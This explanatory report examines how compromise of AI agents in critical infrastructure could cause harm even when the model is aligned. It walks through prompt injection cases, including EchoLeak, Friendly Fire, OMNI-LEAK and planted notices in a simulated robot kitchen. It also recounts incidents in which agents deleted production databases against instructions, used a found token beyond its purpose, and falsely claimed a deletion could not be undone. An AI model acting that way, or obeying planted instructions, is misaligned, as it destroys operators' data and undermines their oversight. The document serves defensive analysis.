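# AI in critical systems as an attack surface: how compromise can make even an aligned model dangerous

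## What makes an AI system critical, and why alignment may not settle it

A critical system is one whose failure could cause harm too large or too lasting to correct afterwards. Power grids, waterworks and chemical plants are standard examples. Their operators have used statistical models and machine learning for many years, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. AI agents are newer. An agent is a language model connected to tools, data and memory so that it can take actions as well as answer questions.

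An AI system becomes critical when an operator gives it authority over equipment of this kind. A system's authority is the set of actions it can take without anyone else's approval. Whether a system is critical therefore depends more on how it is deployed than on the model. The same model may draft letters in one office and open valves in another, with the same weights (the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output).

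This report is about how other people can influence what an AI model does, whereas much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about the model's own goals. A system is compromised when an attacker gains such influence, whether through its inputs, weights, software or provider. Its attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to do this.

### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn from failure, but *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argued that AI developers will at some point lose this way of learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for two decades, calls this point the "first critical try". It is the first time that people run an AI at a level of intelligence where, if it is unaligned, it kills everybody. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems before then, but if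 the first critical try fails, nobody is left to learn from it. Yudkowsky attributed practically all of the lethality to having to succeed on that try. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the history of any such project into the time Before an AI could kill its makers and the time After. Alignment can be tested only Before but has to hold After. They compare this to trying out a colleague as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct shows little about what he would do with an army. They argue that the problem remains even if developers trick a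 weaker AI into believing it has a chance to seize power and train it to decline, because an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick is a different AI from one that sees a real chance.

The underlying worry is that a model could have bad goals. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains this by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but once humans had control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. Training likewise rewards outward behaviour, and may leave a model with inner drives that nobody intended and that show only once the model has more power. Such a model could be dangerous without being malicious. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the reviewer Kraus (2025) regards the case as open.

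However that dispute ends, part of the reasoning also applies to compromise. Suppose an operator has given an AI system authority over something that can do irreparable damage. Tests show how the system behaves when nobody attacks it, or when a friendly tester attacks it with methods the tester knows. The operator cannot rehearse the case that matters most, an attack by a hostile expert who has studied the defences and chooses the moment. Most cyberattacks, however, leave survivors who fix the vulnerability and warn others, so defenders normally get retries. The concern about a first critical try applies only to a compromise that could do irrecoverable damage before anyone had learned from it, and many attacks on infrastructure would fall well short of that.

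### Aligned in what sense, and with whom

Whether an aligned model can be dangerous depends partly on how alignment is defined. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He meant this to describe the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys you apples in the belief that you like them, when you prefer oranges, is aligned but mistaken. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave an example of a misaligned AI, one that wants a great many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

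The apple example matters for security because someone could falsely tell the assistant that you asked for apples. The assistant would still be aligned, but the liar would decide what arrives in your kitchen.

*AGI Ruin* instead judges alignment by outcome. Yudkowsky says that he does not care how anyone gets there, and that if there are any survivors, you solved alignment. On that reading, a system that an attacker uses to cause extinction was never aligned, and securing it is part of the alignment problem. Some of the disagreement over whether alignment is enough is about what the word means. Christiano's sense is more useful here because it separates the model's motives from everything else that can go wrong. With two additions, the definition is that an aligned model tries to do what its *legitimate* principals intend, *within limits they would endorse*.

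A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the system is meant to follow. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. The model should treat everything else it receives, such as documents, search results and tool outputs, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should note that they are there and not simply carry them out. The rule is sensible, but applying it takes judgement because a language model receives orders from both principals and strangers as text.

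### The argument

The claim that a critical system can be dangerous without a misaligned model comes down to four steps.

1. An operator gives an AI system authority over actions, some of which would do serious harm at the wrong time or in the wrong amount.
2. Which actions the system takes depends on its weights, its inputs, the software around the model, and the provider that supplies or runs it.
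3. An attacker can alter any of these.
4. So serious harm can follow even if the developer succeeded in building a model without bad goals.

Whether Premise 1 holds is a factual question about each deployment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, reports that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. On the same page, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The argument is worth having because of the gap between that advice and how agents are being used.

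Premise 2 is almost purely descriptive. The agencies list an agent's parts as the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, and note that each widens the attack surface.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. The argument needs it to hold only for some attackers, those with enough skill, money or luck, though it would be false if applied to any attacker at any time. CISA and its partners assume the weaker version when they warn that manipulated data, models or deployment software can produce wrong outcomes or bypass safety measures. This version supports only the weak conclusion that harm *can* follow.

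An attacker can feed a model false information or tamper with the software around it without changing its goals, but rewriting its weights may change those goals, in which case the model that does the damage is no longer aligned. Step 4 still holds, because it claims only that the developer's success in aligning the model did not prevent the harm. But "an aligned model became dangerous" is strictly true only if the attacker left the weights intact.

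ASD's ACSC and its partners give an example of harm that doesn't require the agent to have bad goals. An organisation deploys an agent to install software patches and, to make this easy, lets it write almost anywhere on the company's machines. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of who came through the firewall. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks its legitimate privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. The insider needed no special access because the organisation had given the agent too much.

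### From the office to the pump

Office computers handle information and are usually called information technology, or IT. Operational technology, or OT, consists of the computers that monitor and control physical processes. Engineers often picture the two as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model. The first two columns below follow the version that CISA and its partners use, and the third applies it to an imaginary water utility.

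| Level | Typical equipment | At a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | The tank gauge, the pump motor, the valve |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers | The box that starts and stops the pump |
| 2, local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | The control-room display for one pumping station |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management | Years of flows and levels, the daily pumping plan |
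| 4 and 5, business networks | Office IT | Email, maintenance tickets, billing |

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that directly switches pumps, valves and breakers. Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. The separation is valuable because the safety system can act without approval from the main controller or an AI.

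Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data that the utility has exported from the plant. CISA and its partners encourage operators to push data outward so that the AI has no standing access to the plant network. An agent that sends orders to the plant needs a path into that network, and an attacker who controls the agent can use the same path.

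### Why integrity comes first

Security engineers try to protect three properties, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies to AI systems. Confidentiality means keeping information such as weights and training data secret, and the typical breach is the theft of a model's weights. Availability means keeping the service running, which an attacker can prevent by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure. The paper's example of an integrity breach is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

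Integrity matters most for a system with authority over machinery. A stolen copy of the weights does not by itself let a thief operate a pump, though it may help them plan a later attack. An outage is visible, and staff can often switch to manual control if they still know how, but CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI erodes those skills. When integrity fails, the system keeps running with the same authority and appears normal while doing the wrong thing.

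Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, observe that other protections can backfire without data integrity, since encrypting corrupted data locks in the errors. Their examples include the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, which cut power to 55 million people after a control-room process failed to refresh, and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight control repeatedly pushed the nose down on faulty sensor data until the aircraft crashed. Both failures happened without an attacker and show how much damage a system can do on bad information while its operators think it is working. An attacker would have the further advantage of choosing that information.

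The 737 MAX also shows a gap in the definition of integrity that Banerjee and Aarne use, which covers what goes into building and running a model. A sensor can send a false reading to a model that nobody has tampered with. Schneier and Ottenheimer count the authenticity of incoming data as a separate kind of integrity, and a critical system needs both kinds.

Integrity is also the property that gets too little attention, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Outages cost companies revenue, so they already have a financial incentive to maintain availability. For confidentiality, a report by the research institute RAND provides a detailed framework for securing model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity, and they think attacks on it may be harder to catch in AI than in ordinary software. A security tool can flag a changed line of code, but poisoned training data becomes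 part of the model's learned behaviour. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse and can be revealed by benchmarks, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker.

### An agent that schedules pumps

The imaginary water utility described earlier now has an agent that plans when to pump. The agent reads tank levels, demand forecasts, electricity prices and maintenance tickets. It fills the tanks at night, when power is cheap, and keeps enough water in reserve to fight a fire. It can start and stop pumps without asking anyone. We assume it is fully aligned, meaning that it tries to keep clean water in the pipes at a fair price, as the utility intends.

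An attacker could intervene in four places.

- **Inputs.** A maintenance ticket contains a sentence addressed to the agent, telling it to keep a certain pump off. This is prompt injection: text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Or the attacker falsifies the tank gauge, so that an empty tank looks full.
- **Weights.** Someone has tampered with the model before the utility installed it. It plans sensibly for months, until a particular trigger appears in its data.
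- **Surrounding software.** The agent orders the pump on, and a compromised program between the agent and the PLC passes on the order as "off".
- **Provider.** The utility rents the model from an outside company. An attacker inside that company can replace the model or cut it off, for this utility and for every other customer.

How much the agent's good intentions help depends on where the attack happens. The agent might recognize that the ticket is suspect, since the request is odd and comes from someone without the authority to make it. The false gauge reading contains no request to refuse, so at best the agent notices that the level doesn't fit the flow. In the third case, the agent decided correctly, but its decision had no effect on the outcome. In the second case, and in the fourth if the attacker swaps the model, the agent may no longer have good intentions.

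A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a society, with recovery very slow or impossible. One town with dry taps is a serious problem but hardly a catastrophe, and engineers can refill a tank. The example shows how control passes to an attacker, but a catastrophe would require something more, such as a far more dangerous process or many utilities failing together for the same reason.

The argument also doesn't show that such an attack is likely, since all four of its steps can be true of a pumping station that nobody ever attacks. To estimate the probability, you would have to know who has a motive, what access they need, how often defences hold and how much damage a single successful attack does.

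Alignment still helps. A misaligned agent with the same authority over the pumps could cause harm without an attacker, and an aligned one that finds a strange ticket may alert the control room. But the utility also has safeguards that do not depend on the agent's motives. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They mostly cite unreliability and delay, and they list hostile takeover separately in their table of risks. Their advice also helps against takeover because it addresses premise 1. An attacker who takes over an agent that can only propose a pumping plan gains much less authority.

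## What AI systems are already allowed to control

How much an attacker gains by taking over an AI system depends on what its operator lets it do. As of late 2026, the AI systems that operators and regulators describe in industrial plants and air traffic control mostly advise people, though some small models inside industrial controllers act without human approval. The agents with the most freedom administer cloud servers, and some of them have deleted live data with no attacker involved.

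### Four grades of authority

"Human in the loop" can describe quite different arrangements, so it helps to separate four grades. For the pump-scheduling agent, they would look like this:

1. Advice: the agent suggests running a pump tonight, and an operator decides and starts it.
2. Action after approval: the agent prepares the command, and the pump starts once an operator confirms.
3. Action within fixed limits: the agent starts and stops pumps by itself, but a separate controller blocks any command that would drain the tank below a set level.
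4. Free action: the agent can send any command that its account permits, and nothing else checks it.

Strictly speaking, an agent has authority only if it can act, whether freely or within limits, but its advice can still do damage when people follow it. Amazon acknowledges that one recent outage in its online shop involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames systems that let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

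Approval protects only if the person reads what they approve. An agent can also have different levels of permission for different actions. For example, it may be allowed to read any file but need confirmation to delete one.

### Inside the plant

December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners lists AI uses for each level of the Purdue Model. The agencies don't grade these uses, so the last column is an inference from their descriptions.

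| Level | AI uses in the guidance | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensor readings serve to train predictive models or to spot large deviations | None, a source of data |
| 1, local controllers | Small pre-trained models in some modern PLCs detect anomalies, balance loads and maintain a known safe state | Action within fixed limits |
| 2, local supervision | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Advice |
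| 3, site-wide supervision | Models predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend operating decisions | Advice |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Agents and language models improve workflows; other models analyse plant and office data together to detect threats | Anything from advice to free action |

The agencies include both established and potential uses, so the table shows where AI can be used in a plant, not how many plants use it.

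AI comes closest to the machinery at level 1. A model that balances loads inside a PLC cannot wait for a person to approve each adjustment. PLCs have always switched equipment without human approval, by following rules that engineers wrote. A trained model replaces some of those rules, but engineers cannot read it the way they read a rule. CISA and its partners warn that this makes errors harder to diagnose.

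Language models are a poor fit for the lower levels. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. AI systems in general may also be too slow for the strict timing of a control process. But a system on the business network can affect the plant. The guidance gives autonomous defence of both OT and IT as an example for levels 4 and 5. A defensive program that blocks a suspicious connection might cut a pumping station off from its control room.

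An operator may also acquire AI unintentionally. According to the same guidance, some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies expect more devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control". A utility that replaces an old controller could then give a model authority that nobody there had discussed.

For electricity grids, the guidance mentions models, built in by vendors, that predict changes in grid frequency. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand, so a good forecast gives operators time to correct the balance. The agencies class these models as operator-facing, which makes them advisory. If a company connected the forecast to software that adjusts generators automatically, the same model would be acting within limits. None of the uses the guidance lists by level involves a language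 model dispatching power.

In 2016 Google was using machine learning to recommend data-centre cooling settings to its staff. In 2018 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, within safety limits that the staff had defined. The local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and the staff could take back control at any time.

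### Air traffic

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026, starting with flights at three airports around Washington. On 10 November the agency said it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic across the country (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*).

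SMART uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed the airspace's capacity. FAA specialists in Washington review the results and send recommendations to the agency's command center in Virginia. The command center forwards them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act.

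SMART, the FAA's AI-enabled air traffic tool, gives advice. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet, calls it a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the agency as saying the tool cannot take control of an aircraft. An attacker who controlled SMART could recommend routes that cause congestion, but the routes would take effect only if staff accepted them, and controllers would still keep the planes apart.

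Nearly all of this information comes from the agency that bought the tool, and outsiders have had little chance to check it. More than two dozen lawmakers called for a pause in the Washington rollout and asked how the FAA had tested SMART for safety and trained its staff. Pope notes that the November announcement did not address their questions. The controllers' union did not help design, test or implement the system, according to a statement in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). When a telecommunications outage grounded flights nationwide on 13 November, SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

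SMART has also influenced few flights so far. The FAA credits it with helping to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. If that covers the whole period since launch, it comes to fewer than four flights a day. Staff can review that few recommendations closely, but we don't know whether they will review them as closely once SMART covers the whole country. This matters because human review is what keeps the tool advisory.

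In the opinion piece *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco objects that the debate over SMART comes years too late. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system on commercial aircraft that tells pilots to climb or descend when another plane gets too close. Bianco describes it as augmented by AI and points out that it takes authority away from air traffic control in critical moments. Pilots normally still fly the manoeuvre, so ACAS X could count as advice too, but they have seconds to respond and almost no opportunity to check the instruction. This gives ACAS X much more influence over a flight than SMART has.

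### Agents that administer servers

Several companies have given AI agents access to "production", the live systems that their customers depend on. Some of the resulting accidents are public, along with the permissions that made them possible.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in production was supposed to change, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

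Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. He said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Without that separation, the agent could still change production data during the freeze, even though it had been told not to and was supposed to get approval before acting.

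On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Raj relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. The agent had run into a mismatch in login details during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an API token, which serves as a program's password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane says the token was meant only for adding and removing web domains. It also allowed whoever held it to delete storage without a confirmation step.

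Railway, the company that hosted the database, largely agrees about how the deletion happened. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that the agent used a token stored on the customer's machine and that Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any other program. Railway recovered the data, but in the meantime some of PocketOS's customers could not find the records of people who had arrived to pick up their cars. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

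Both agents wrote apologetic explanations when their users questioned them, and the press quoted these at length. The explanations are poor evidence of what went wrong and harder to check than the agents' permissions, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The most disputed accident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a customer-facing system in December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same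 permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It attributes the interruption to a user error, a misconfigured role that it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It says that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. A senior AWS employee had told the newspaper of at least two such outages, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that, in its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted a production environment.

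The two sides disagree more about blame than about permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it later made peer review mandatory for production access. It also says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user configures it otherwise. That default would put Kiro at the grade of action after approval, but if the newspaper's sources are right, it was acting freely that day. Amazon has a point that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake, but the incident is still relevant to how much authority AI holds because the role was available to an agent.

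An agent can gain control over a system whose owner never gave it any. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had modified the booking system without approval. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

All of these accidents were minor compared with the failure of a power grid or waterworks, but an attacker who had taken over any of these agents would have had the same permissions.

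### What nobody has counted

There appears to be no public survey of how much authority AI holds in infrastructure. Public information comes mostly from product launches and embarrassing accidents. A utility that lets a model adjust its pumps has little reason to announce it, and journalists are unlikely to write about it unless something goes wrong. Australian and partner agencies state that AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, but they don't quantify this in their statement.

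Companies that sell AI security products publish some figures. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Even if every case is genuine, the count doesn't show how often agents fail unless we also know how many are running. TechTarget reports that SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers and found that only 48% always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. That suggests human review is often weaker than it looks, but SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool and so profits from such concerns, and the survey covered programmers, not control-room staff.

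A useful census would need to ask operators whether they use AI, which actions each system can take without approval, and whether software enforces the limits or the agent is only instructed to follow them. Without that last question, Replit's customer could have answered honestly that his agent needed permission to change anything, even though that limit was only an instruction.

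## Turning an obedient agent against its operator with planted instructions

An attacker might be able to misuse the permissions of an agent like Replit's just by placing a request where the agent will read it, without stealing a password or tampering with the model. Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed.

### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's short paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in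 that directory.

Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

It is hard to say which line of code was wrong. Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging notes was correct when written, but became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories. The system directory also held other sensitive files, so programmers would have had to update the check whenever someone added one.

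Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. The customer gave it the right to write to the customer's own files, and Tymshare gave it the right to write to the system directory. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using, so it carried out the customer's request with Tymshare's authority.

Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a single object that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The customer would have to supply one with the request. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, so knowing the file's name would not help.

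### One stream of text

A language-model agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its operator gives it access to email, a database or a set of pumps, and other people supply the text that determines how it uses that access. The compiler could distinguish a file name from the rest of its input, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It has to infer from wording and context which passages are orders. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the failure to separate orders from content "instruction boundary collapse".

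Attackers can give an agent malicious instructions in two ways. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model directly, for example by telling a customer-service agent to disregard its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read, and may never have access to the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview.

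Indirect injection matters more for critical systems because outsiders usually can't log in to them, but can often send an email or file a maintenance ticket.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C., the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. He wrote it because he had noticed that many security professionals treat prompt injection as a new version of a problem they already know how to fix.

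SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website has a search box for surnames, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever the visitor types into a prepared line of SQL. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, the database may execute it, because nothing marks where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins. An attacker can sometimes read or change the whole database this way.

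The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the placeholder. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats whatever the visitor types as a surname to search for and never runs it as a command.

This works because a database handles commands and values differently. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. A developer can make attacks harder by labeling an email as untrusted, but the labels are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Blocking known phrases also offers limited protection, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated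 in the way SQL injection can be, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

David C's argument shows that nobody can guarantee that an attack will fail, whereas a parameterised query does guarantee this for SQL injection. The argument does not rule out that a model might become so good at telling instructions from data that attacks rarely succeed. People also read orders and quotations in one stream of text, and they mostly tell them apart. How much the missing guarantee matters depends on the agent's authority. A recruiter can tolerate an occasional undeserved interview, but an operator may not be able to tolerate even one wrongly opened valve, especially if the attacker can keep trying.

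He advises judging a design by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model. Otherwise, he recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what the agent can do, rather than relying on keeping malicious text out.

He also worries about timing. Attackers exploited SQL injection from the 1990s, the attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made them rare. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of software, and they may go through a similar period of breaches without an equally good remedy to end it.

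### An email and a code review

In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. It follows the instructions and puts confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacts that address to load an image, which sends the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

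Microsoft had several defences in place, and the attack got past all of them. The email was worded like a normal request to its human recipient, so a filter for injected instructions missed it. Software that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one particular way. A list of approved sites for loading images included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites. The last two failures were ordinary software mistakes that a company can find and fix permanently. But the filter failed to recognise an instruction, and a different wording may still get past it even though this one no longer does.

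Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI system in commercial use, but Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of attacks already familiar from a dozen products. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of anyone using the flaw against real victims before the company deployed a fix in May 2025.

According to Willison, a system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Sabotage requires less, because an attacker who wants to stop a pump doesn't need to get any data back. The agent only has to read untrusted text and be able to operate the pump.

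An agent that looks for security holes in other people's software has to read untrusted text, which some other agents can mostly avoid. On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published "Friendly Fire", an attack on such security-checking agents. The institute's researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf planted instructions in material accompanying a piece of third-party software, then had coding agents check the software for security problems. The agents ran the attacker's program on the user's computer.

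The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the models as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, so these were not old or weak systems. Both tools were standard installations, but according to The Hacker News (2026), they were running in a mode that lets the agent approve its own commands. A user who had to approve each command would have had a chance to stop the attack.

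The AI Now Institute doubts that human approval would help much, since people who must approve many commands under time pressure tire of reading them. It advises against using agents in critical infrastructure at all, arguing that models cannot reliably tell untrusted data from safe instructions and that no change to the model will fix this. David C starts from nearly the same premise but concludes only that designers should limit the damage. The proof of concept shows that an attack can succeed against these tools in this mode, but it provides little evidence about agents with narrower permissions, so it can't settle which of them is right.

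### The procurement agent

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners published guidance on AI agents that includes a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker uses one weak component to gain control over a company's payments.

1. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it launches the agent.
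2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust what it does without checking.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses in its work.
4. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, which it carries out with its own permissions. An ordinary user could not have done these things.
5. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, and no alarm goes off.

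The third step can be dangerous even when the tool has little authority of its own, because the tool sends text back to the model and that text can contain instructions. A tool that looks up exchange rates, for example, seems harmless because it can't pay a supplier, but its answers go straight to an agent that can. As in Hardy's story, the danger arose when someone widened a program's permissions. A review at launch could not have covered the tools and other agents that became involved later.

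The logs look legitimate because everything in them is true. A typical entry records which account acted, what it did and when. The procurement agent did approve the payment, under its own identity and with permission. Software that searches for suspicious behaviour usually compares an account's actions with its normal ones, and approving payments is this agent's job. The entry does not include the planted sentence that caused the approval. Tymshare's system would likewise have recorded a compiler writing to a file it was allowed to write to.

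An investigator would therefore need to see what the agent had read. David C suggests keeping the model's full input and output where necessary, as well as a record of its tool use. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that the resulting logs are huge and repetitive, and that it is hard to find anything useful in them.

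### When agents trust one another

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this scenario in *OMNI-LEAK*. They built a small office system in which a coordinating agent passed work to two others, one that looked things up in a staff database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The software let only privileged users reach the private table, so an attacker without those privileges could not get the numbers by talking to the agents.

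The attacker instead planted text in the public table. When a privileged user asked a routine question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text. It then fetched the social security numbers, which it could do because the user had the right to see them. The agent then told the coordinator to send them to an outside address, and the email agent did so. The access control worked as designed, but it checked only whose session it was and could not tell that the request came from the attacker's text.

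Naik and colleagues ran this attack 3,000 times on each of five models, combining 20 versions of it with five routine questions and three database sizes. They counted a run as a success only if the correct data reached the correct address. Four models were vulnerable to at least one version, and Claude Sonnet 4 to none. The results show that a single planted text can pass through several agents, though whether it does depends heavily on the model.

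A model's resistance may also depend on who seems to be asking. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models, current in July 2025, to install malicious software on a test machine. Seventeen complied when the instruction was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a document the agent had retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on, including those that had refused the same command before.

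This may be because developers have trained models to be wary of people and documents, but much less wary of other AI agents they work with. The tests used purpose-built systems in which the agents could run commands on a computer, and newer models may do better. But an operator who sees each agent refuse when tested separately can't assume it will also refuse in a group.

### Notices in a robot's kitchen

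None of these attacks moved a physical object. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) came closer, with 252 runs in a simulated kitchen where a language model planned the movements of one to three robots. The robots had chores such as putting food in the fridge, and the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg, or to shut a knife in the microwave. The attacker could either alter the written task or plant text in the robots' surroundings, such as a notice on a counter. The planted text went directly into the robots' observations without being read by a camera, so notices probably succeeded more often than they would in a real kitchen.

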